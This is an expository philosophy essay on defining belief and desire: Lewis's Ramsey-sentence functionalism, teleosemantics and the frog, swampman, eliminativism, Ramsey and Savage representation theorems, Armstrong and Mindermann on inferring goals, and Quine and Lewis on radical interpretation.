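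Next, we replace B and D with the variables x and y throughout, which gives T(x, y). This isn't true or false by itself, because x and y don't name anything, but it is true *of* some pairs of states and false of others. Lewis said that a pair it is true of *realizes* the theory. Finally, we claim that there is such a pair:

∃x ∃y T(x, y)

In words, there are two states such that rain in front of Martha's open eyes causes her to be in one, a cold causes her to be in the other, and the two together, but neither alone, cause her to carry her umbrella when she leaves the house. This sentence has no mental words, but we can still use it to predict that Martha will carry her umbrella if she has a cold and leaves the house in the rain with her eyes open. Ramsey had observed that any conclusion in the old terms that follows from the original theory also follows from its Ramsey sentence.

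To get definitions, we say that the mental terms name the two members of the only pair that realizes the theory:

B = the state x such that, for some y, (x, y) is the only pair that realizes T

D = the state y such that, for some x, (x, y) is the only pair that realizes T

These definitions avoid the circle between belief and desire. The definition of B still requires a partner for B, but it identifies the partner by its causes and effects, without using the word "wants". Similarly, neither of the equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 4 gives us x until we know y, but together they give x = 7 and y = 3. The definitions also handle the woman who loves walking in the rain. She is in state x but not state y, so she leaves her umbrella at home.

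However, the small theory does not pick out a single pair. Rain affects Martha's retinas, then her optic nerves, then various parts of her brain, and the state of each helps make her carry the umbrella if she has a cold. Any of these states could be x. Lewis thought the terms of a theory with several realizations name nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two.

The solution is to add more to the theory. Martha also comes to believe that it is raining when she hears it on the roof with her eyes shut, and the belief makes her bring in the washing even if she doesn't mind getting wet. The state of her optic nerves does not fit these additions. With enough additions, one can hope that only one pair will fit.

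### From platitudes to neurons

Lewis proposed collecting all the platitudes about how mental states, sensory stimuli and bodily movements cause one another that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Since a few may be wrong, he required only that most be true of the states in question, for example at least two out of three. He also allowed a description to pick out something that nearly fits it. If the detective's only mistake was to say that Y went up to the attic at 11:17 instead of 11:37, "Y" still refers to the person who went up.

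Nobody invented "belief" and "desire" as terms in a new theory. Lewis called the story that somebody did a myth, and credited it to Wilfrid Sellars, but he thought it was a good myth if the words mean what they would have meant had it been true. His evidence that they do was that the platitudes seem almost true by definition, which would also explain why so many philosophers found behaviourism plausible.

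If he was right, physiologists may one day have no choice about whether to identify mental states with neural ones:

- The belief that it is raining is the state with causal role R (by definition).
- Neural state N is the state with causal role R (by physiology).
- So the belief that it is raining is neural state N.

Quine needed Ockham's razor to conclude that anxiety *is* a bodily state, rather than just always being accompanied by one. Lewis's argument doesn't need it, because the conclusion follows from the premises. A dualist has to reject one of those premises, and would probably say that anxiety involves a feeling as well as causes and effects. This reply is less tempting for belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists have written as if propositional attitudes have no characteristic feel, though some disagree.

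### What a role leaves open

The example treated "believing that it is raining" as a single name. A complete theory can't name every belief this way, because there is no limit to the things people can believe. Lewis answered that there is only one state of belief, which relates people to propositions much as temperature relates objects to numbers. The theory then needs general laws. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, gives several, including, roughly, that if someone wants p, believes that p will be true if q is, and is able to bring about q, then she brings about q, unless she has conflicting desires or prefers another way of getting p. This law holds whatever p and q are, just as a physical law relating force and acceleration holds whatever the numbers are.

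Laws like this distinguish beliefs from desires, but they don't determine what a particular belief is about. Martha may carry her umbrella because she wants to stay dry and believes it will keep her dry. She would carry it in the same way if she wanted to please the god of umbrellas and believed that carrying it would please him.

Adding causes helps, because rain usually causes her belief and gods do not. But the neighbour's lawn sprinkler sometimes causes it too, by spraying her window. If a belief were about whatever causes it, hers would be about rain *or sprinklers*, and she would be right when the sprinkler fools her. This is the *disjunction problem*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, its best-known version comes from Fodor's "Semantics, Wisconsin Style" (1984). If both dogs and blows to the head cause a certain mental state,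 why does it mean *dog* and not *dog or blow to the head*?

Lewis's account of content started from everything a person thinks. As Stalnaker (2004) summarises it in *Lewis on Intentionality*, the correct interpretation of someone's total theory is roughly the admissible one that comes closest to making the theory true. Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan instead tried to connect single mental states with things in the world. *Information and Content* reviews several such theories and requires them to be naturalistic, so they must explain, for example, why Martha is mistaken about the sprinkler without assuming from the start that she means rain.

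### Flies and pellets

A frog flicks out its tongue at a passing fly, and also at a small dark pellet thrown past it. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues reported that some fibres in the frog's optic nerve respond strongly to small, dark, moving objects. Philosophers writing about misrepresentation have used the frog so often that Allen, in *A Tale of Two Froggies*, calls it their fairy-tale animal.

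We can call the frog's inner response to flies and pellets "the signal". If the signal means *fly* or *food*, the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. If it means *small dark moving thing*, the frog is right about the pellet and merely unlucky.

Dretske began with a definition of information. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he held that a signal carries the information that a fly is present only if the probability that one is present, given the signal and the background conditions, is 1. A signal that pellets also trigger therefore cannot carry that information. On this definition, no signal can carry false information, which makes it hard to see how a mental state could be mistaken.

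Dretske first answered that learning fixes content. When Martha teaches Tom to say "It's raining", she corrects him until only rain makes him say it. The information his response carries at the end of the lessons becomes its content, so if a sprinkler sets it off later, he is mistaken. Fodor objected that a sprinkler would have set it off during the lessons too, if there had been one. If Fodor is right, the response carried only the information that there was rain or a sprinkler, even at the end of the lessons.

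In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske relied more on function. Suppose an animal's inner state indicates food, and rewards connect the state to a movement towards the food because it indicates food. The state then acquires the function of indicating food, and it can fail to do so, as a fuel gauge can fail to indicate the fuel level.

On this account, content also helps explain behaviour. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Dretske distinguished "triggering" causes from "structuring" ones. Rain outside the window may trigger Tom to reach for his umbrella, but his response to rain became connected with that movement because it indicated rain while he was learning. This partly answers Kim's worry that mental properties make no difference to what happens. Kim could still reply that once the connection exists, it works the same way whatever its history.

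Dretske's account doesn't help much with the frog, which doesn't have to learn to snap at flies. He thought that such instinctive behaviour is explained by the history of the species and involves no belief. Even if evolution can take the place of learning in his account, it is unclear whether the frog's signal means flies or small dark moving things, because in the ponds where frogs evolved it presumably indicated both about equally well.

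Fodor's solution in *Psychosemantics* (1987) was *asymmetric dependence*. He wanted to explain what Lancaster University's *Fodor*, a set of course notes, describes as robustness, the fact that a mental state can mean *cow* even though other things sometimes cause it. A horse on a dark night might make Martha think "cow". Fodor argued that horses can do this only because cows do. If cows did not cause the thought, horses would not cause it either, but if Martha learned to recognise horses in the dark, cows would still cause it. A state therefore means *cow* if

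- it is a law that cows cause it, and
- anything else that causes it does so only because cows do, while cows would cause it even if nothing else did.

The frog's response to pellets does not depend on its response to flies in the way Fodor requires. Flies and pellets look the same to the frog, so it could hardly stop responding to one and go on responding to the other. Both set off the signal because they are small, dark and moving. By Fodor's conditions, the signal therefore means "small dark moving thing", and he accepted that a frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake.

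This is a reasonable result for frogs. It is harder to explain why the dependence holds in Martha's case. Fodor could not give the obvious explanation, that she means *cow* by her thought and mistakes the horse for a cow, because he wanted to explain the meaning by the dependence. He needed another reason to believe that horses would stop causing the thought if cows stopped causing it.

Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), explained function by the history of natural selection. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is why animals with hearts survived and had offspring. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) defends this historical account. Something can have a function that it rarely or never performs, so the account allows for error.

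*Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains that signals, in her theory, have a sender and a receiver that evolved together. A signal's meaning depends on the receiver. *Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates this with monkeys' calls, whose content depends on how the monkeys that hear them behave. If a call makes them run up the nearest tree, and this is the right thing to do when a leopard is nearby, the call means that there is a leopard.

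In the frog, the sender is the visual system and the receivers are the systems that work the tongue and digest the catch. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when they caught food, so the signal means *food*, and the frog is wrong about the pellet. On Millikan's account, it would still be wrong in a laboratory where nearly everything it snapped at was a pellet, because what the signal means does not depend on what usually happens. One reason, given in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, is that there are too many usual cases. A red face, for instance, may be a sign of sunburn, exertion, overheating or embarrassment.

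Fodor objected that natural selection cannot distinguish between descriptions of the same prey. The flies that frogs ate were all small, dark and moving, so it is equally true that frogs survived by snapping at flies and that they survived by snapping at small dark moving things. Millikan can answer that the flies' darkness never nourished a frog. That seems right, but we still have to choose between describing the prey as *fly*, *food* or *protein*, since all three were present whenever snapping helped.

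A contributor to the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* pointed out that any informational or biological relation our thoughts have to cows, they also have to stages in the lives of cows and to undetached parts of cows. Likewise, every frog that ate a fly also ate undetached parts of a fly. So these theories, at least in Millikan's version, can explain why the frog is wrong about the pellet, but they don't remove the kind of indeterminacy that Quine found in translation.

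### A frog with no past

In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks out of the swamp, goes to his house and seems to write articles. Davidson believed the copy would have no thoughts, because it had never learned the meaning of any word.

Suppose that lightning instead turns some mud into a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of our frog. Both frogs snap at the next fly. The duplicate's inner states have the same causes and effects as the original's, so by a functional definition of Lewis's kind the two are in the same mental states. Fodor's conditions give the same answer, since they depend on laws and on what would happen in other circumstances. (One version of his theory also required that the right sort of thing had actually caused the state at some time,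 but the first fly would take care of that.)

According to Dretske and Millikan, however, the duplicate's signal means nothing, because the duplicate has learned nothing and has no ancestors. In Millikan's theory, even its heart doesn't have the function of pumping blood. In Dretske's theory, the duplicate could acquire beliefs later if it were able to learn.

This is harder to accept for a duplicate of Martha. The duplicate would answer our questions about the weather and take her umbrella when it rained, and we could predict her behaviour well by supposing that she believed it was raining. Millikan accepted this strange result. She offered her definition of function as a theoretical one, which doesn't have to agree with what people would say about imaginary cases. Similarly, chemists don't change their account of water just because people might mistake another clear liquid for it.

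The defence is fair but limited. No such duplicate has ever existed, and Millikan aimed to explain real animals, but belief reports would be as useful for predicting the duplicate as for predicting Martha. If we value these reports for their predictions, their value does not depend on the history of the creature they describe.

A physicalist can give either answer. Physicalism requires at minimum that the physical facts settle the mental facts, and the physical facts include facts about the past. The duplicate and the original differ physically only in their pasts, but that difference could still make them differ mentally.

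### Too few believers or too many

Functional definitions also have trouble with creatures that differ from us. If the definition of belief mentions eyes, hands and umbrellas, it excludes an octopus and perhaps a paralysed woman. Lewis allowed that different neural states may occupy the same role in different species, or even in different people. In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), he added that a person can be in pain even if his state does not play the usual role of pain in him, as long as it plays that role in most members of his kind. Likewise, the paralysed woman can believe that it is raining if she is in the state that plays the role of that belief in most people.

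To cover the octopus, the definition must be looser. It might mention only "inputs" and "outputs" instead of eyes and hands. But Ned Block argued in "Troubles with Functionalism" (1978) that far too many things would then have minds. He imagined a rich sheik who controls Bolivia's economy and arranges its flows of money so that they cause one another in the same pattern as somebody's mental states. If anything can count as an input or output, including payments into and out of the country, the economy would have beliefs under this definition.

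Lewis's method rules this out because the old terms keep their ordinary meaning. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* requires a theory's realizations to fit a fixed interpretation of these terms, so an interest payment can't count as rain falling in front of somebody's eyes. But keeping such terms brings back the problem of the octopus. A functionalist needs descriptions of stimuli and movements that are general enough to cover animals unlike us but still exclude Bolivia. "Moves away from what damages its body" might be one such description, but a functionalist would need more of them.

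### If nothing plays the roles

More worryingly, Lewis's definitions imply that if everyday psychology is badly wrong, there are no beliefs or desires, just as X, Y and Z do not exist if the detective's story isn't even roughly true of anybody. Lewis said so himself, and added that mental terms "stand or fall together". Chemists similarly concluded that phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, does not exist when they found that nothing does what it was meant to do.

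Churchland thinks that beliefs may go the same way. His view is *eliminative materialism*, according to which everyday psychology is so defective a theory that neuroscience will eventually replace it. He has three main complaints about it:

- It explains very little about sleep, mental illness, memory, or how people catch a ball on the run. Nor can it explain how infants learn, because handling beliefs is itself something they have to learn.
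- It has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks. People once explained the wind and the sea by their moods, and the theory has since lost most of this territory.
- It does not connect with the sciences, from physics to neuroscience, that increasingly explain how human bodies work.

He concludes only that we should take elimination seriously.

The complaint about scope is weak, since a theory that fails to explain sleep can still be right about why people carry umbrellas. The charge of stagnation seems exaggerated. Freud's unconscious desires and Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers know rules of grammar they can't state both extended everyday psychology a good deal, whether or not they were right. The lack of connection with neuroscience is more serious, but it counts against beliefs only if every legitimate kind must match a physical one, and money is a legitimate kind that doesn't.

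Churchland's best argument is against people who think that functional definitions protect belief from scientific refutation. Alchemists held that a spirit called mercury made metals shiny and easy to melt. When chemists had a better theory, an alchemist might have said that being "ensouled by mercury" was really a functional state, defined by the disposition to reflect light, to liquefy when heated, and so on. Alchemy would then describe an abstract level of organisation, and no discovery about atoms could refute it. Churchland thinks that functionalists defend belief in the same way.

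The parody shows that it is too easy to find some functional definition that saves a bad theory. It is less effective against Lewis, who did not try to protect everyday psychology from refutation. His definitions require inner states that have the effects the platitudes describe, and he admitted that there might be none. He left vague how closely the states must fit the platitudes. Physicists kept the word "atom" after they split the atom, although it had meant "indivisible", whereas chemists dropped "phlogiston". Lewis and Churchland could agree on all the facts about the brain and still disagree about whether belief is more like the atom or phlogiston.

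Churchland also describes what might replace belief. The brain's real states, he suggests, may be like solid figures in a space of four or five dimensions, and the sentences we assent to may be only thin projections of them. Alternatively, people might connect their brains directly. He estimates that the fibres between the two halves of a human brain can carry more than 200 million bits per second, compared with fewer than 500 for spoken English. People with such a link might not need sentences, and so would be unlikely to explain one another by the sentences they believe.

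Many philosophers have replied that eliminativism refutes itself. They argue that Churchland's claim means something only if it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate it. But if the claim is true, there are no beliefs or intentions, so it is a meaningless string of noises and cannot be true.

Churchland answers that this argument assumes a theory of meaning that depends on everyday psychology, which is the thing in dispute. He borrows a parallel from Patricia Churchland, in which someone in the seventeenth century denies that living things contain a vital spirit. A critic replies that if this were true, the speaker would have no vital spirit, so he would be dead and his words would mean nothing. The critic has assumed that vital spirit is what makes people alive.

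This reply defeats the charge of incoherence. But biologists who rejected vital spirit could eventually explain what makes something alive. Churchland has not yet given a comparable account of what makes a sentence meaningful or worth accepting, if belief has nothing to do with it, and only speculates about what one might look like.

### Whether Quine would count a role

Lewis's approach meets even the demand for translation, though it translates the whole mental vocabulary together rather than one word at a time. Quine would not be fully satisfied with the result, since Lewis let the old terms include non-extensional expressions such as "because" and "it is a law that", and took belief to be a relation to propositions. Quine could replace the propositions with quoted sentences, but he would still have to deal with the laws.

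Lewis's account also yields type identity, but only within a species, or perhaps within one person, because members of different species may share a role without sharing any neural state that occupies it. Dretske and Millikan have to give up type identity between contents and neural kinds, since the duplicate has the same neural states as the original but not the same beliefs. They can still accept token identity, on which each particular belief is a particular neural state, just as each banknote is a piece of paper even though a physically identical piece of paper can be a forgery. Churchland denies that there are beliefs, so he has nothing to identify with neural states, but he agrees that the physical facts settle the matter.

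A description of a role can be short enough for Quine's 1980 test, unlike the endless either-or list that worried him. But it still fails, because it mentions rain and umbrellas and the test allows only physiological terms. A historical account is even further from passing, since no description of the nervous system alone could distinguish the frog from its duplicate.

Quine would probably have treated a role, like dissolving in water, as only the sign of a state. The sign is enough if there is one mechanism to find. If different states fill the role of a belief in different people, Quine would have had the same reason to doubt that the belief is a single state as he had to doubt that the vapors were. Lewis would have seen no problem, because he thought people who share a belief only need states that play the same role.

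## Working out beliefs and desires from choices

Lewis defines beliefs and desires by their causes and effects, so applying his definitions requires finding inner states that fit. A physicalist might hope to skip that search and infer beliefs and desires from people's choices. Quine suggested something similar when he said we could rely on people's bets if we distrust what they say.

But any choice, like carrying an umbrella, depends on both a belief and a desire. If Martha refuses to pay a pound for a ticket that wins ten pounds if it rains, she may doubt that it will rain, or she may care very little about winning ten pounds.

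### Ramsey's method

Frank Ramsey showed how to separate belief from desire in "Truth and Probability" (1926). He assumed that people choose the option with the highest *expected value*. To calculate it, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by how strongly the person believes it will happen, on a scale from 0 to 1, and add up the results.

Ramsey needed a proposition that the person half believes and does not care about for its own sake. He called propositions of the second sort *ethically neutral*. Suppose Martha prefers an evening at the opera to an evening of washing up, and doesn't care how a certain coin lands. We let her choose between two gambles:

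- the opera if the coin lands heads, and washing up if it lands tails;
- washing up if the coin lands heads, and the opera if it lands tails.

If she were more confident of heads than of tails, she would take the gamble that gives her the opera on heads. If she finds the two gambles equally good, she must believe to degree 1/2 that the coin will land heads. Let h be that degree of belief, and let O and W be the values to her of the opera and washing up. Then

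hO + (1 − h)W = hW + (1 − h)O

which simplifies to (2h − 1)(O − W) = 0. Since O and W differ, h = 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* points out that this assumes her degrees of belief in a proposition and its negation add up to 1.

We can now use the coin to measure how much she values other things. We can call washing up 0 and the opera 100, just as water freezes at 0 and boils at 100 on the Celsius scale. If she finds dinner out exactly as good as a coin toss that gives her the opera on heads and washing up on tails, dinner is worth 50. If she finds a new book exactly as good as a toss that gives her dinner on heads and washing up on tails, the book is worth 25. We can keep halving the gaps as long as we can find suitable outcomes.

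Finally, we offer her the opera if it rains tomorrow and washing up if it does not. Suppose she finds this exactly as good as getting the book for certain, and the weather makes no difference to how much she enjoys any of these things. If r is her degree of belief that it will rain, then

100r + 0(1 − r) = 25

so r = 0.25. Other prizes should give the same answer. If they do not, she has no single degree of belief for the method to measure.

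Ramsey at first treated subjective probability as a psychological quantity, but in his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* he treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

### What a representation theorem proves

Ramsey's method works only if Martha's preferences fit together in the right way. A *representation theorem* states conditions that are enough for this. The best-known one comes from the statistician Leonard Savage (1954), whose conditions include these:

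- Of any two options, she prefers one or finds them equally good.
- If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- If two options have the same result in the rain, her preference between them depends only on their results in dry weather.
- There are enough options for us to compare her beliefs and values finely.

If her preferences meet all of Savage's conditions, there are a probability function P and a *utility* function U, which measures value, such that

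she likes A at least as much as B if and only if Σ P(s) U(A in s) ≥ Σ P(s) U(B in s).

Here s stands for each way things might turn out, and "A in s" is the result of option A if they turn out that way. Savage also proved that there is only one such P, and only one such U apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The theorem doesn't imply that anything in Martha's head corresponds to P or U, and it doesn't apply to everybody. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a guaranteed million dollars to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. But many of them also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No utilities can produce both preferences. If the utilities of nothing, one million and five million are 0, m and f, the first preference requires 0.11m to be greater than 0.10f, and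 the second requires it to be smaller.

People with these preferences still have beliefs and desires, so having them can't simply be a matter of meeting Savage's conditions. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that several attempts to explain degrees of belief and utilities through representation theorems are each either inaccurate or uninteresting.

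### Preferring and choosing

*Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* describes the standard theory as taking rational preference as primitive and constructing probability and utility from it. Preference is itself a mental state, so a physicalist who stopped there would have explained two mental notions in terms of a third. That is useful, but it doesn't explain belief without assuming some mental state.

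He could instead treat preference as a disposition to choose. Martha prefers the opera to dinner if she would choose the opera when those were her only options, just as sugar is soluble if it would dissolve when put in water. This leaves out some preferences, since she may wish that it had not rained last Sunday and nobody can offer her that. It also makes indifference hard to detect, because she has to pick something even when she doesn't mind which. We could test for indifference by adding a penny to one option and seeing whether she then always chooses that option.

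The more serious problem is how to describe what Martha chooses. Suppose she ticks a box marked "opera if it rains". Physically, her hand has moved a pen, but she has chosen a gamble on the weather only if she understood the words and believed we would give her the prize. If she thinks we are cheats, her hand may move in the same way, and Ramsey's method will give the wrong figure for how strongly she believes it will rain. This is much like the circle Chisholm found in behaviourist definitions of belief.

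Elliott (2021) likewise argues in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* that a person's options depend partly on what he believes he can do. Elliott concludes that choices fall far short of determining beliefs and desires, and that the theorems of Ramsey and Savage give no good reason to think otherwise.

### A half or a quarter

Even if we can describe Martha's choices without assuming anything about her beliefs, different beliefs may still predict the same choices. On one interpretation, she believes to degree 0.5 that it will rain, and benefits count the same in the rain as in the dry. On another, she believes it only to degree 0.25, but everything that happens to her in the rain matters three times as much. The table gives possible values for carrying an umbrella and for leaving it at home.

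| Interpretation | Option | Value if it rains | Value if it is dry | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain 0.5, equal stakes | Umbrella | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Rain 0.5, equal stakes | No umbrella | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Rain 0.25, stakes tripled in rain | Umbrella | 24 | 4 | 9 |
| Rain 0.25, stakes tripled in rain | No umbrella | 0 | 10 | 7.5 |

Both interpretations predict that she will take the umbrella, and they agree about every other choice whose results depend on whether it rains. Both give rain and dry weather equal weight. On one interpretation, each weight is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and on the other, the weights are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. Every expected value is therefore 1.5 times as large on the second interpretation, so the same option always comes out best.

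This does not contradict Savage's theorem. Savage assumed that a prize is worth the same however things turn out, which rules out ten pounds being worth three times as much to Martha in the rain. That may be a sensible assumption about ten pounds, but her choices between bets on the weather do not test it.

The interpretations do differ on whether she would rather be out in the rain with an umbrella or out in dry weather without one. With equal stakes she would prefer the dry weather, by 10 to 8, and with tripled stakes she would prefer the rain, by 24 to 10. But nobody can offer her a choice of tomorrow's weather. We could ask her, but then we would be relying on what she says and would have to know what her words mean.

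Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, raised a different doubt about uniqueness. The preferences that let us represent someone as having subjective probabilities also let us represent her as having degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we simply assume that she maximises expected utility. Suppose we multiply each of Martha's probabilities by nine and add one. Her 0.25 for rain becomes 3.25, and her 0.75 for dry weather becomes 7.75. Certainty becomes 10, but the new numbers for rain and dry weather add up to 11, so they are not probabilities on any scale. Her options still come out in the same order if we say that she subtracts one from each degree of belief before multiplying it by the value of the outcome.

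This looks rather like changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* discusses whether such alternatives are different psychological models or only notational variants, and proposes a way to tell. In the conversion above, Martha is still more confident of dry weather than of rain, so a physicalist can probably accept both sets of numbers as descriptions of one state of mind. That reply doesn't work for the umbrella table, because someone who thinks rain as likely as not differs from someone who thinks dry weather three times as likely as rain, whatever numbers we use.

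### Goals and mistakes

So far we have assumed that Martha is good at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them, but their argument applies to any observer.

They call what someone would do in every situation her *policy*, π. They explain her policy by pairing a reward function R, which scores what she might do in each situation, with a *planner* p, which contains all her skills and biases and turns a reward function into a policy. A pair explains her behaviour if p(R) = π. The observer already knows π perfectly, so watching her for longer won't help.

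Any reward function fits her policy π, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and produces π. This is unsurprising, since the result allows absurd planners. We would expect a preference for simpler explanations to exclude them.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that it does not. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three absurd explanations turn out to be almost as simple as any explanation can be:

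- Martha wants nothing, and her planner produces her actual behaviour whatever she wants.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she does, and she does it.
- At every moment she wants not to do what she does, and she always fails.

Any program that contains her goals and her planner can compute her policy from them, and a few more lines of code can turn that policy into any of the three explanations. So none of the three can be much longer than the shortest possible explanation.

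A sensible explanation also has a mirror image that fits the same policy π and needs only two more minus signs. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R), then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. For example, if the sensible explanation is that Martha wants to stay dry and is fairly good at it, the mirror image is that she wants to get wet and goes about it in exactly the wrong way.

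Both results depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, since a language could have a one-word name for the sensible explanation. Goodman's "grue" raised the same difficulty for Quine's limit on length. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, arguing that it must include every bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to reproduce such details.

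Most people would still agree that Martha wants to stay dry. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that people did not learn these assumptions from observation alone.

The proofs concern only behaviour, so a physicalist may want to look inside Martha's head. Suppose a neurologist finds a state that becomes active when Martha thinks of staying dry and steers her towards umbrellas. It is natural to call this state a desire to stay dry, but someone could call it an aversion to staying dry and say that Martha's aversions steer her towards what she dislikes. Lewis would answer that people usually do what they think will get them what they want, a platitude that helps fix the meaning of "want". On this view, the neurologist needs this assumption to know what "desire" means, although she did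 not get it from the brain.

### Two translation manuals

We could also ask Martha what she wants. This helps only if we can understand her answer, which brings back Quine's indeterminacy of translation.

In *Word and Object*, Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and a man says "Gavagai". The linguist finds that the man assents to "Gavagai?" when he can see a rabbit and dissents when he can't. Quine called the range of stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent to a sentence its affirmative *stimulus meaning*. The linguist can match "Gavagai" with "Rabbit" by affirmative stimulus meaning if she treats each as a whole sentence.

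The trouble begins when she divides sentences into words. "Gavagai" might apply to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits, since wherever there is a rabbit there are parts of one. She could point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but she must first decide which of the man's expressions means "is the same as". If he says yes, she can use one manual to translate his answer as saying that the ear and the foot belong to the same rabbit. With another, she can translate "gavagai" as "rabbit part" and the other expression as "is part of the same animal as". Quine thought both manuals could fit everything the man is disposed to say, as long as each included suitable changes elsewhere.

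The indeterminacy spreads to belief because an ascriber reports what the man believes in her own words. Depending on which manual she uses, she reports that he believes there is a rabbit or that he believes there are undetached rabbit parts. Either report fits his behaviour. The difference may seem slight here, because anyone who believes one of these things can easily infer the other. Quine expected more serious differences for sentences further from observation, where one manual might offer a translation that another translator would reject outright.

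Noam Chomsky made the main reply in 1969. He argued that translation has only the *underdetermination* common to all theories, which always go beyond the evidence for them. Two theories in physics might fit every observation, but we would not conclude that there are no facts about electrons. Similarly, one translation manual may be right even if we can't find out which.

Quine answered that the physical facts don't determine translation. Even if we knew the position and movement of every particle, including those in the speaker's brain, both translation manuals would still fit, so for a physicalist there would be no fact about which is right.

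This answer assumes that reference is not a hidden physical relation. George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, contrasts it with paternity. Whether a man is the father of a child is a fact about the two of them, even if nobody can discover it. Quine thought that saying a stranger's word "gavagai" refers to rabbits is just adopting a manual that pairs it with "rabbit", so if two manuals do equally well, no further fact makes one of them right and the other wrong. George observes that Quine assumed this view more than he defended it.

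Someone who thinks that causes or natural selection determine what words refer to will therefore reject the step. However, these theories don't easily explain why "cow" refers to cows rather than to undetached parts of cows, which gives Quine some unexpected support.

Critics have also accused Quine of contradicting himself, because he insisted that his own word "rabbit" refers to rabbits. If a neighbour called Smith speaks just as Quine does, then either both men's words seem to be indeterminate or neither's do. George replies that when Quine asks about Smith's word, he is asking how to pair it with his own, but when he says that his own "rabbit" refers to rabbits, he is using his language in the ordinary way, without translating. Quine can therefore say without doubt that he believes there is a rabbit, while allowing that someone else could translate him differently.

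George finds a more damaging problem in Quine's notion of assent. The linguist's evidence is what people assent to and dissent from, so Quine needs assent to be something observers can see, which rules out inner agreement. Assent can't simply be saying "Yes" either, because a student may say it to please his examiner without agreeing. Quine once suggested that assent might be a set of activated muscle fibres, but George points out that nobody can see these outside an operating room. If the linguist has to judge that a speaker *agrees*, she is already making a judgment about his mind before she translates anything.

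### Charity and Lewis's radical interpretation

Davidson and Lewis hoped to reduce the number of acceptable interpretations by adding constraints. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson described an interpreter who notices that a man called Kurt holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby and false otherwise. She could translate the sentence as "It's dry" and suppose that Kurt is always wrong about the weather, which would be another mirror image. Under Davidson's principle of *charity*, she should interpret Kurt as being right about most things wherever she plausibly can, and treat his beliefs as largely consistent. Davidson's argument for anomalous monism relies on the same requirement.

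Davidson admitted that holding a sentence true is an attitude. He started with it because an interpreter may be able to tell that a speaker holds a sentence true before she knows what it means. In a 1980 paper, he started instead with the speaker's preferences about which sentences are true, and used a version of Ramsey's method to work out beliefs, desires and meanings together. This approach assumes fewer mental notions at the start, but it still assumes some.

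Lewis was more ambitious in his own "Radical Interpretation" (1974). He asked how we could work out a person's beliefs and desires, and what their words mean, if we knew all the physical facts about them, including what they would do in other circumstances. He finds the beliefs and desires first and then uses them to find what the words mean, so he does not need to know at the start which sentences the person holds true.

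In the later form of the theory, as Elliott explains it, a *scheme of interpretation* assigns a system of beliefs and values to each total physical state that a typical person can be in. For the scheme to fit, each state must make her behave in a way that has the highest expected value according to the beliefs and values assigned to that state. Also, when new evidence moves her from one state to another, the beliefs assigned to the new state must be the old ones updated by the rules of probability. For example, if Martha believes to degree 0.4 that there will be dark clouds and to degree 0.2 that there will be both dark clouds and rain, then on seeing dark clouds she should believe to degree 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, that it will rain.

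Lewis thought that this theory, without its technical details, was "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". But he argued that fit is not enough. Elliott gives numbers for three possibilities that agree about everything a person, Martha, will ever do or experience. For example, they could be three answers to whether the author of the Iliad could see. The values measure how much Martha would like each possibility to be true.

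| Possibility | Belief, first scheme | Value, first scheme | Belief, second scheme | Value, second scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born blind | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Went blind later | 0.2 | 6 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Could see | 0.3 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

Both schemes give the three possibilities a total belief of 0.6 and leave 0.4 for everything else. The average value of the three, weighted by belief, is 7 in both. Since nothing Martha does or experiences distinguishes between the three possibilities, only these totals and averages affect her choices. Her evidence and choices therefore fit both schemes perfectly, even though in the first she thinks the poet is as likely to have been sighted as blind, and in the second she rules out his having been sighted.

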